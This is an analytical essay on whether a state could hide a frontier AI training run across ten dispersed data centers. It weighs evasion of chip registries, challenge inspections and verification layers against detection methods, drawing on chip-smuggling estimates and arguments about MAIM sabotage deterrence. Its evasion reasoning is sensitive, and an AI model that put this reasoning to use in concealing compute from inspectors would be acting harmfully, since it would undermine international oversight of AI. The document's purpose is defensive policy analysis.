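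*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Officials usually reprimanded the employee and warned of prosecution under the Espionage Act, according to Secrecy News (2014), which cites the same official history. There was roughly one case for every 80 workers Patterson counted. At that rate, a program with 800 people would have about ten. The true rate per person was lower because many workers came and went.

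Most of this talk did little harm. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Post archives* list one post about a March 1944 article on the Los Alamos laboratory and another that finds few signs of German penetration. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) also says officials kept the program secret from Germany and Japan. But Soviet spies got into Los Alamos and several other sites, and their information helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner.

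Los Alamos was supposed to be the most secure site. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted tight control over the scientists, while the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they needed to speak freely with one another. Four known Soviet spies worked there, according to Jill Gibson, a communications specialist at the laboratory. One was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who helped develop the bomb's implosion design. A spy in a place where scientists shared ideas could learn much more than one of the thousands of workers at a production plant.

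The government didn't know how badly it had failed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes an official history, written in 1944, which claimed that agents had prevented any substantial leak to foreign spies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the FBI learned about another of the four, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, from an informant in 1955, but the public didn't hear of him until 2019. The ministry could likewise believe for years that its ten sites were secret while a rival was reading its reports.

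### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat soon afterward. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medical products, and it did some real civilian work, but its institutes secretly developed plague, anthrax and other diseases as weapons. By common estimates, it employed at least 30,000 people.

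Western intelligence agencies had suspicions long before they had proof. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was not part of Biopreparat and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described the program's size and the diseases it was studying. American and British officials used his information to press for visits, and in January 1991 they toured four sites, where their hosts denied making weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

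Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is probably the best evidence that a state can spread a secret program across many sites without quickly exposing it. Foreigners could know that an institute existed and even photograph it without learning its purpose. However, the Soviet Union restricted foreign travel and watched its scientists closely, so Biopreparat's employees had few chances to talk. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectors. A democracy with the same number of staff might not have kept the secret for 15 years.

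### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium. It did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited, and more of it elsewhere. The inspectors checked what Iraq had declared and had little practical ability to search for anything else.

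Iraq's purchases exposed part of its nuclear program. In March 1990 British customs officers stopped a shipment of American-made capacitors that Iraq could have used in nuclear detonators. The manufacturer had reported the suspicious order to American officials, who then helped run a sting. But an intercepted shipment doesn't reveal where the buyer's laboratories are. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, the list of bombing targets contained only two nuclear sites when the air war began in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than 20.

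Those inspectors had much greater powers because the United Nations had imposed the inspections on Iraq after its defeat. An Iraqi engineer who defected in 1991 described one of the enrichment methods, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of weapons documents. Even inside the country, inspectors needed informants and records to establish what Iraq had been trying to do.

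### Fordow

Iran built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was building a new plant. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant's location four days later, more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there.

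American officials said they had watched Fordow for several years using several kinds of intelligence, and had become confident about its purpose only as construction advanced. They didn't say how much of the intelligence came from informants. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and analysts who studied the documents concluded that Iran had originally designed Fordow to make uranium for weapons.

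Fordow was the only one of the four programs at a single site, and foreign services found it quickly. That fits the argument for dispersal, but a simpler explanation is that foreign governments were searching hard for a second secret enrichment plant after an Iranian opposition group exposed one at Natanz in 2002. Iraq had received much less scrutiny in the 1980s.

### Why known programs are a biased sample

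Historians can study a secret program only if somebody exposed it or a government chose to reveal it. Suppose foreign services discovered two of ten dispersed programs and eight of ten single-site programs, and the rest stayed secret. A historian would know about ten programs, all of them discovered, and couldn't tell that dispersal had reduced the chance of discovery from 80% to 20%.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program suggests that some secret programs might never enter the historical record. The country built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk announced the program in 1993. Foreign governments had long suspected it, but if he had said nothing, the public might still know very little about it.

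Data centers also differ from weapons plants in ways that affect leaks. Uranium and anthrax can leave physical traces, while the ministry uses much the same chips as a commercial company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the data centers and chips have a noticeable physical footprint. The ministry would need only a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's workforce. But it would have to buy chips from a small group of suppliers, and its employees could carry away far more information than Fuchs could write down.

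### What people can learn that satellites cannot

Satellite images often don't show who uses a data center or what for, and ground sensors don't solve this problem. The sensors can pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment, but somebody has to place them nearby, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular building.

A person inside the program could reveal much more. Mulligan argues that some secrets, including leaders' intentions and information on computers with no outside connection, will remain available only from human sources. He also thinks people who work on AI may have reasons to talk beyond the usual ones of money and ideology. Some are troubled by the technology's dangers and might help a foreign government if they believed it would develop AI more carefully.

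How much an informant could reveal would depend on the job.

| Person | What that person might know | Would ten sites mean more such people? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder or guard | The location of one site | Yes |
| Site technician | The location and approximate number of chips | Yes |
| Chip supplier | The total purchase | Probably not |
| Budget official | The cost, and perhaps a list of all the sites | Probably not |
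| Researcher | The model's purpose and test results | Probably not |

Most of the additional people would know little about what the model could do. The ministry could keep its researchers in one office and let them operate all ten sites remotely, so technicians would only need to know how to keep the machines running. But even a technician who reported the location of one site could help satellite analysts find similar buildings. The foreign service would have to check the report. Mulligan warns that AI makes it easier for informants to invent convincing information and forge evidence to support it.

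The model itself is a bigger problem for the ministry. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy, and at 3.8 terabytes the ministry's model would fit on a portable drive. Encryption and strict access rules would make theft difficult, but the ministry would have to enforce them in ten buildings instead of one. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a working copy could measure the model's capability directly, without knowing where the other nine sites were.

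## Whether treaty inspectors would count sites or chips

A foreign intelligence service may find one of the ministry's sites through a photograph or an informant, but it can't walk in and count the chips. Treaty inspectors could do that and also demand the purchase records. How much the ministry gained from having ten sites would then depend on whether the inspectors had to count sites or chips.

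### The treaties that exist so far

No AI treaty with inspectors is in force. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI, but talks don't give either country a right to enter the other's data centers.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. Governments that join must report to one another on how they apply it, but nobody inspects their data centers.

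The convention also does not cover the ministry's work. Article 3 lets a government exclude activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes national defense altogether. Even if the convention had inspectors, the ministry could openly train its model in one large building, so it would gain nothing by spreading the training across several sites.

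A treaty can also partially exempt military work. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must tell the agency how much and may not use the material for weapons. An AI treaty could exempt military computing on similar terms. A defense ministry could then analyze drone footage on exempt chips without hiding them, and would need secrecy only if it used them for forbidden training.

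Countries that want to restrain each other's most dangerous AI may not accept a military exemption. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checks need to withstand deliberate cheating, especially when a treaty doesn't exempt military AI and a cheater could gain a strategic advantage. Suppose the ministry's government has joined a treaty that covers military training, and the ministry decides to break it.

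### Four kinds of rule

The table compares the ministry's two options under four rules that negotiators might choose. The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from MIRI's draft treaty, and the site limit of 20 megawatts is only an example.

| Rule | What inspectors check | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per site (20 megawatts) | The size of each site | Five times the limit | Each site is within the limit |
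| Limit per training run (10²⁴ FLOP) | All the computing that goes into a model | 450 times the limit | 450 times the limit, but inspectors have to add up ten sites |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, and where | 88,000 H100-equivalents missing | 88,000 H100-equivalents missing |
| Challenge inspections | Buildings that someone suspects | One visit can reveal everything | One visit reveals a tenth, and inspectors have more buildings to choose from |

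The ministry can legally avoid the site limit but not the training limit. Even one site's share of the run, 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 45 times what the training limit allows. But inspectors can't enforce that limit unless they know what the chips are doing, and an inspector who watches one site may not know how many others contribute to the same model.

A chip registry makes dispersal a disadvantage. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that distributed training is less efficient, so an evader has to obtain and hide more chips. If DiLoCo requires 1.6 times as much computing, the ministry would need about 141,000 H100-equivalents to finish the same model in 100 days, so it would have to keep 53,000 more off the register. It could instead train for longer on the original number of chips, but that would give inspectors more time to find them.

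Dispersal helps the ministry most against challenge inspections, because inspectors can visit only so many buildings. Suppose they can't account for 20 data centers of about 100 megawatts and 400 of about 10 megawatts, and the treaty allows 18 visits a year. If the ministry's program is at one large site and inspectors choose at random among the 20, they have a 90% chance of visiting it within a year. If the program is spread across ten small sites and they choose at random among the 400, they have about a 37% chance of visiting at least one.

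The numbers of sites are invented, but the limit of 18 inspections a year comes from New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Rahman cites those inspections as a precedent for short-notice visits. They are a weak precedent for finding secret sites, since they covered facilities the two countries had declared, and they stopped in 2020. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but in its first 25 years no member asked for one. Inspectors might therefore make far fewer than 18 visits a year to suspected AI sites.

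With a chip registry, inspectors would only have to compare the chips in a building with the list. Some 8,800 unregistered H100-equivalents would break the treaty whatever they were used for. Without a registry, inspectors who found a 10-megawatt data center would have to prove that it was helping to train a forbidden model, and Rahman doubts that they always could.

The ministry could refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND and four co-authors, suggests that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. The other members could also presume that the government was hiding something worse, as they can in nuclear agreements.

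### Six layers of verification

Baker and his co-authors say inspectors have to check that governments and companies are telling the truth about the computing they declare, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. The second task includes looking for "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centers.

The paper proposes six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which it calls layers:

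1. Security features inside the chips could record traces of what each chip does.
2. Network taps could intercept the data that chips send one another and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors could measure things like power use, and inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work on chips they trust.
4. Whistleblower programs could encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff could expose inconsistent stories.
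6. National intelligence services could collect evidence from people, computers and communications.

The third layer works a little like a tax audit. Suppose sensors at one of the ministry's sites suggest that the chips there have carried out 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the ministry has declared only 10²⁵. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work to check that it was real, then ask what the other 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations were for. The layers are designed to keep models, code and data confidential, which a defense ministry would probably insist on.

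If the ministry declared all ten sites but lied about their work, the taps and sensors could expose the lie at any of them. Splitting the training could make the lie harder to maintain, because the sites would have to exchange large updates. If the ministry kept the sites secret, inspectors couldn't install taps or sensors there. The first three layers would then help only if inspectors had a reliable count of all the chips, so that they could tell some were missing.

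That leaves the three layers that depend on people. Suppose each has a 50% chance of exposing a secret program. If they are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

But a government that frightens its staff into silence makes them less likely to report a violation or admit one in an interview, and harder for a foreign service to recruit. If all three layers succeed or fail together, the chance of detection is still only 50%.

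The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and his co-authors expect that governments could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon. They consider satellite images less robust and treat them as a supplement instead of a layer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, similarly separates the search for covert projects from the monitoring of declared organizations and chips.

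### How MIRI's limit works

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sets a very low size limit. It leaves up to sixteen H100 chips unregistered, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. MIRI chose a limit that ordinary people wouldn't exceed by accident. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as the treaty's members monitored them.

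The draft also tries to stop people from dividing one large cluster into many small ones. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

1. They are in the same place.
2. The connections between their machines have a combined capacity above 25 gigabits per second.
3. Someone has networked them to do work together.

The second test reflects the speed of ordinary internet connections. Almost no home connection reaches 25 gigabits per second, and developers used to consider anything slower impractical for training a large model. Each of the ministry's ten sites would need to send about 31 gigabits per second, so together they would fail this test as well as the third. Their 88,000 H100-equivalents would count as a single cluster.

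Rahman studied distributed training for MIRI and found a weakness in enforcement. The third test already covered a network of tiny sites, however slow its connections. But if inspectors found one site with fewer than 16 chips, its owner could deny that it was part of a network, and a site that small would be legal on its own.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed and a small cluster of them could hold a large model while staying under the original limit. A cluster now also needs to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

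An evader would then have to train a smaller model or divide a larger one among several sites, either of which wastes computing. MIRI estimated that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, but Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper's figure is more useful because it applies to a stated amount of training. Without the memory limit, his cheapest design at that scale costs $31 million, so the amendment would add about $15 million. That might deter a small company, but it is half a percent of the ministry's budget.

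At larger scales, the original limit on computing capacity is already a serious obstacle. Rahman's cheapest design for 10²⁶ FLOP needs $3.8 billion of hardware spread over thousands of unregistered sites. It already stays within the memory limit, so the amendment wouldn't raise its price. The ministry could carry out a run 4.5 times as large at a single site for less money. Rahman also estimates that the scattered run's model would be only as good as one that an efficient data center could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute in the ministry's run.

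These figures come from a simulator. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to networks with up to 250 times as many copies. He says the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if they are far off, thousands of tiny sites would probably still be a poor choice for a state that could build ten bigger ones.

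If the ministry were already breaking the treaty, it would gain nothing from obeying the 16-chip limit at some sites. It would probably ignore the limit, build its ten sites and hope that nobody noticed the missing chips. The memory limit would not affect that plan, because each site is already far too large to be legally left unregistered. The draft describes a possible secret project with undeclared chips as a significant challenge, and relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections for further assurance.

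### How countermeasures fare against states

Rahman rates six countermeasures according to how well they would work against private evaders and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
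| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

He recommends the first four. Limiting internet speeds would burden everyone else, and evaders could easily disguise their traffic.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place would send it a coded question, and the chip would send back an answer that only it could produce. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers from the server. This wouldn't identify the building, but inspectors would notice if thousands of chips answered from the wrong country or stopped answering.

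Most chips already in use can't do this, and their owners can't always add the feature. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret code could also fake its location. A state can exploit these gaps more easily than a company, because it can smuggle chips on a large scale or order a domestic manufacturer to make some secretly. That probably explains most of the drop from high to medium.

The ratings are Rahman's judgments, and he doesn't attach probabilities to them, so a "medium" countermeasure might catch a state one time in three or two times in three. He also rates the measures only against distributed training, not against an evader at a single site. Estimating the ministry's added gain would require rating every measure against both arrangements. Challenge inspections would probably do worse against ten sites than against one, while whistleblower programs might do slightly better because more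 people would know something.

Rahman concludes that none of the usual intelligence tools would be enough on its own against a determined state, but that combined with the other measures they could expose a secret network. This is plausible, though nobody has tried such a combination against a government that was hiding AI chips.

### How many chips a state could withhold

Inspectors can use a registry to expose the ministry only if they know roughly how many chips should be on it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide groups of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with", and that it could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts of power for a distributed run. The ministry's main difficulty would then be getting the chips without leaving a record.

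Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI had not yet traced to an owner. The largest hidden cluster anywhere in the world should therefore have fewer than a million chips. This rough limit is too high to rule out the ministry's program, which would need less than a tenth of the missing chips.

Smuggling provides more direct evidence. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

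Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This last adjustment matters most. For example, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 125,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion.

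The second estimate is based on the Chinese market, where reporters had found dozens of dealers in banned chips, some selling a few at a time and others handling thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added chips that buyers had arranged to import themselves. The median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. It is reassuring that the estimates roughly agree, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved sales.

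Many different buyers probably own the 660,000 chips, so they shouldn't all be counted as a secret government stock. Selling them is legal in China, so the dealers were hiding from American officials, not Chinese ones. A treaty would oblige the Chinese government to help find the chips, but a government that intended to cheat could seize some of them before the treaty began. It could also set aside chips it had bought legally or made at home.

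The AI Futures Project tried to estimate this kind of deliberate withholding for *Plan A*. It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before an agreement with the United States, and that China handles the diversion and the United States its side of the plan competently. It gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity by the start of the agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

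Astral Codex Ten describes the method as a process of elimination. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. By this account, they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's range. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

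Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, so the total was about 22 million. The table applies the AI Futures Project's range to that total and compares each resulting estimate with the ministry's 88,000.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Compared with the ministry's program |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten: chips that would remain untraced worldwide | About 1 million, if each chip equals one H100 | 11 times |
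| Epoch AI: chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3 to 18 times |
| AI Futures Project: chips China could withhold | 22,000 to 308,000 | A quarter to 3.5 times |

On all three estimates, a large and capable state might withhold enough chips for a program the size of the ministry's, although at the bottom of the last range it would fall well short. The AI Futures Project's percentages also amount to more chips as the world's total grows. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, and 0.1% of that is 200,000, more than twice what the ministry needs.

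A smaller country would find this harder because it would have fewer chips to withhold and probably no chip factory of its own. In *Plan A*, auditors at the factories would also check where new chips went.

### Why splitting a hidden stock doesn't shrink it

Inspectors who count chips don't need to start with a building. They can work out how many are missing from

missing = acquired − declared − scrapped.

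Suppose the ministry's country has acquired 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, declared 1,880,000 and proved that it scrapped another 32,000. That leaves 88,000 unaccounted for, whether they are in one building or ten.

One of Epoch AI's smuggling cases involved a count of chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 would have been the same whether the missing chips were in one warehouse or fifty. The count didn't show where they were, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none of them went to China.

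The calculation depends on accurate records. If inspectors' estimate of the two million chips the country acquired were off by 5%, the error would be 100,000 chips, more than the ministry is hiding. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where measurement errors can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers, but inspectors would still depend on old sales records from companies that may have closed or lied.

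Splitting could help the ministry if inspectors checked each owner's records separately. Imagine that it takes 8,800 H100-equivalents from each of ten government agencies, and that each agency's records are normally off by about 10,000 in one direction or the other. None of the ten shortfalls would look unusual. But random errors partly cancel when inspectors add the records together, so the typical error in the total is only

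10,000 × √10 ≈ 32,000.

The combined shortfall of 88,000 is almost three times that, too large to dismiss as ordinary bookkeeping errors. Inspectors could therefore defeat this kind of splitting by adding up the whole country's chips before looking at any one agency or site.

Better training methods would make the count less reliable. If the ministry could train an equally good model with half as many chips, it would need to withhold only 44,000, about 1.4 times the typical error. Inspectors could easily mistake a shortfall of that size for poor record-keeping, even if all the missing chips were in one building.

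## Whether dispersal protects a program that has been found

Inspectors who find a forbidden training site can only report it, but a hostile government might try to destroy it. If the ministry has ten sites, its enemies have to disable all of them to stop the training.

### Twenty sites that lose twelve

Suppose a program has 20 equal sites and an attack destroys 12 of them. The other eight have 40% of the original computing power, so the remaining work takes

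20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as long.

If the attack came on day 40 of a run planned for 100 days, the remaining 60 days of work would take 150 days and the model would be ready on day 190, whereas a program at a single site would stop. The ministry would suffer the same slowdown if it lost six of its ten sites.

The single-site ministry could preserve its progress by keeping a backup of the half-trained model somewhere else, but it would still need new chips and a building for them. A new data center could take about two years to build, though the government might take over civilian ones instead. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the ministry needs only about 4% of that. Dispersal would matter more to a smaller country with no civilian data centers to take over.

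### How the surviving sites carry on

With DiLoCo, each surviving site already has a full copy of the model. But the original method made every site wait for the others, so a destroyed site could hold up the rest until someone removed it from the run.

Google's newer, asynchronous version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removes this wait. Its central program, the synchronizer, needs input from only a minimum number of sites, which was one in most of Google's tests. It waits briefly for late sites and gives missing ones a weight of zero. A site that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a working site.

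Google's harshest simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model had 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Training split across eight groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, and the finished models had almost the same test scores. However, the simulated chips came back after a delay, so the simulation did not test a permanent loss such as the bombing of a data center.

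Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an attack, although Google designed it to test the use of spare chips. A training run with four groups of chips sometimes expanded to 16 and then shrank back to four, losing three quarters of its groups without stopping. The 2-billion-parameter model it produced averaged 60.7% on text benchmarks, compared with 60.6% for one trained on four groups throughout. Unlike losses in an attack, however, these departures were planned, and the network stayed intact.

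The ministry could survive an attack without asynchronous training, because engineers can restart an ordinary run on the remaining chips. Google's simulations assumed that a restart takes tens of seconds. That pause hardly matters after one attack, but the delays would add up if attacks or equipment failures kept interrupting the run.

### Why sabotage deterrence favors large, visible sites

The proposal Arnold criticized is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put forward in 2025. They expect states to fear that a rival with superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could dominate them. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, and each would hold back its own project because it expected the others to act. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run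 and escalate to missile strikes on data centers.

The threat is easier to carry out against a few large sites. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and advise states not to protect their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation.

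A reader commenting on an article critical of MAIM lists dispersal among the ways to undermine MAIM. The reader also suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralized even after better training methods made that unnecessary.

The ministry might not be a target. The clearest trigger for an attack that Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. A program behind the commercial frontier is unlikely to reach that point first. But a rival could misjudge the program, or attack it early, as Israel did with Iraq's reactor in 1981.

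### How long an attack could delay a country

One quantitative model estimates how much attacks on computing would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The modeler set a target for "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and projected how fast each country would reach it, assuming that more computing also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The modeler then removed some of the computing from the projection and measured the delay.

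| Attack | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| One strike on 50% to 90% of a country's AI computing | A short delay, because new data centers soon replace the losses |
| Destruction of major chip factories | Almost ten times the delay at its peak, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both together | The attack stays effective until later in AI development |
| Both, followed by destruction of 90% of new computing each month | The greatest delay |

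In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The modeler's overall estimate is a delay of one to five years. The attacked government could also recover much of the loss by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading AI company, which almost cancelled the effect of the combined strike.

These results depend on the attacked country continuing to build data centers on its original schedule. The modeler acknowledges that investors and insurers might abandon the projects, in which case the government would have to pay for them. The projections also depend on a particular forecast of growth in computing and on the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing needed at every scale.

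The model counts the share of a country's computing that an attacker destroys, regardless of how many sites held it, so it doesn't directly measure what dispersal adds. In practice, dispersal would give the attacker more targets. Even with computing as concentrated as it is today, the modeler expects several dozen targets, including chip factories, and considers it enormously difficult to destroy them all in a country with nuclear weapons.

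A rival could stop the ministry's much smaller program by destroying one building. The modeler thinks such a strike is more plausible because the attacker could present it as a limited action. Ten strikes would look much more like the start of a war. Dispersal might therefore make an attack less likely as well as less damaging.

### What could disable every site at once

The ministry's ten sites would not fail independently. Suppose a rival attacks all ten and has an 80% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

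0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

compared with 80% for a single site. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the rival can disable the whole program through something the sites share. The chance of losing everything rises to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11 ≈ 38%.

A single site with the same weakness would have an 86% chance of being lost. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a shared weakness can remove much of the protection that extra buildings provide.

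Software is one likely weakness. One ministry would run all ten sites, probably with the same chips and software, so a flaw that let an attacker into one site could let them into the others. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that a cyberattack could disable every chip in a distributed program if the hardware varied and different organizations ran it. Operators could also switch off the power before the damage spread. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

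A saboteur who controlled one site could also send false updates, which the synchronizer might mix into the model at every site. The damage might not be permanent. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version.

The synchronizer is another shared point of failure. If an attacker destroyed it, each site could continue training for a while, but the copies of the model would diverge because nothing would combine them. The ministry would have to restore the synchronizer from a saved version or move the job elsewhere.

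The sites might also share a power grid. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, lists energy infrastructure among the possible targets of a military strike. Sites on separate grids would be safer than sites on the same grid, but a small country may have only one.

Finally, all ten sites would depend on the same few chip manufacturers, as a single-site program would. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The surviving chips would still work, but the ministry couldn't replace the ones it had lost.

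### More copies for spies to steal

The full copies that let the surviving sites continue also give spies more places to steal the model. If a spy had a 5% chance of stealing it from any given site in a year, and the sites were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% with one site and

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

with ten. The real figure would depend partly on whether an attacker who defeated the security at one site could defeat it everywhere.

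A rival might prefer theft to bombing. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up even if its own AI industry fell behind. The reader who commented on their article suggested counting theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On this view, a rival could defeat the purpose of the ministry's program while all ten sites kept running normally.

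A rival that stole the model during training would get only a partly trained one and would need its own chips to finish training it. A rival with few chips might therefore still prefer to destroy the program, while one with plenty could steal the model and have no further reason to attack.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage are credible. The United States warned in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also argue that attacks may fail because the target can rebuild its data centers or move the training, and decentralized training depends less on particular facilities.

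MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, meaning that the attacker tries to make the project fail. MIRI makes the related objection that it thinks sabotage would only delay the project. It describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them. A few exercises aren't strong evidence, but their results agree with the quantitative model. If delay isn't enough, the attacker may turn to deterrence by punishment and threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Dispersal could therefore protect the ministry's chips but leave the rest of the country in more danger.

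Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project. A rival that has to spend money protecting its sites has less for research. The threat of sabotage may also push it away from the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research. They say that under MAIM, states would act before a dangerous project succeeded, rather than rely on retaliation after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They also argue that some of the critics' concerns, including Arnold's doubts about whether states can observe each other's progress, apply to any race for superintelligence.

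Their reply is strongest on cost, because splitting the program would make the ministry pay for extra sites, security and perhaps a longer training run before any attack. The reply is less convincing on whether the threat would change the ministry's decision. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or is attacked. Dispersal strengthens that objection, because a ministry that expected to keep four of its ten sites would lose less by continuing than by giving in.

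Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to such a ministry is that if a state protects its program and refuses to negotiate, others can take this as confirmation of its hostile intentions and consider stronger action. The ministry might therefore provoke an attack by preparing for one.

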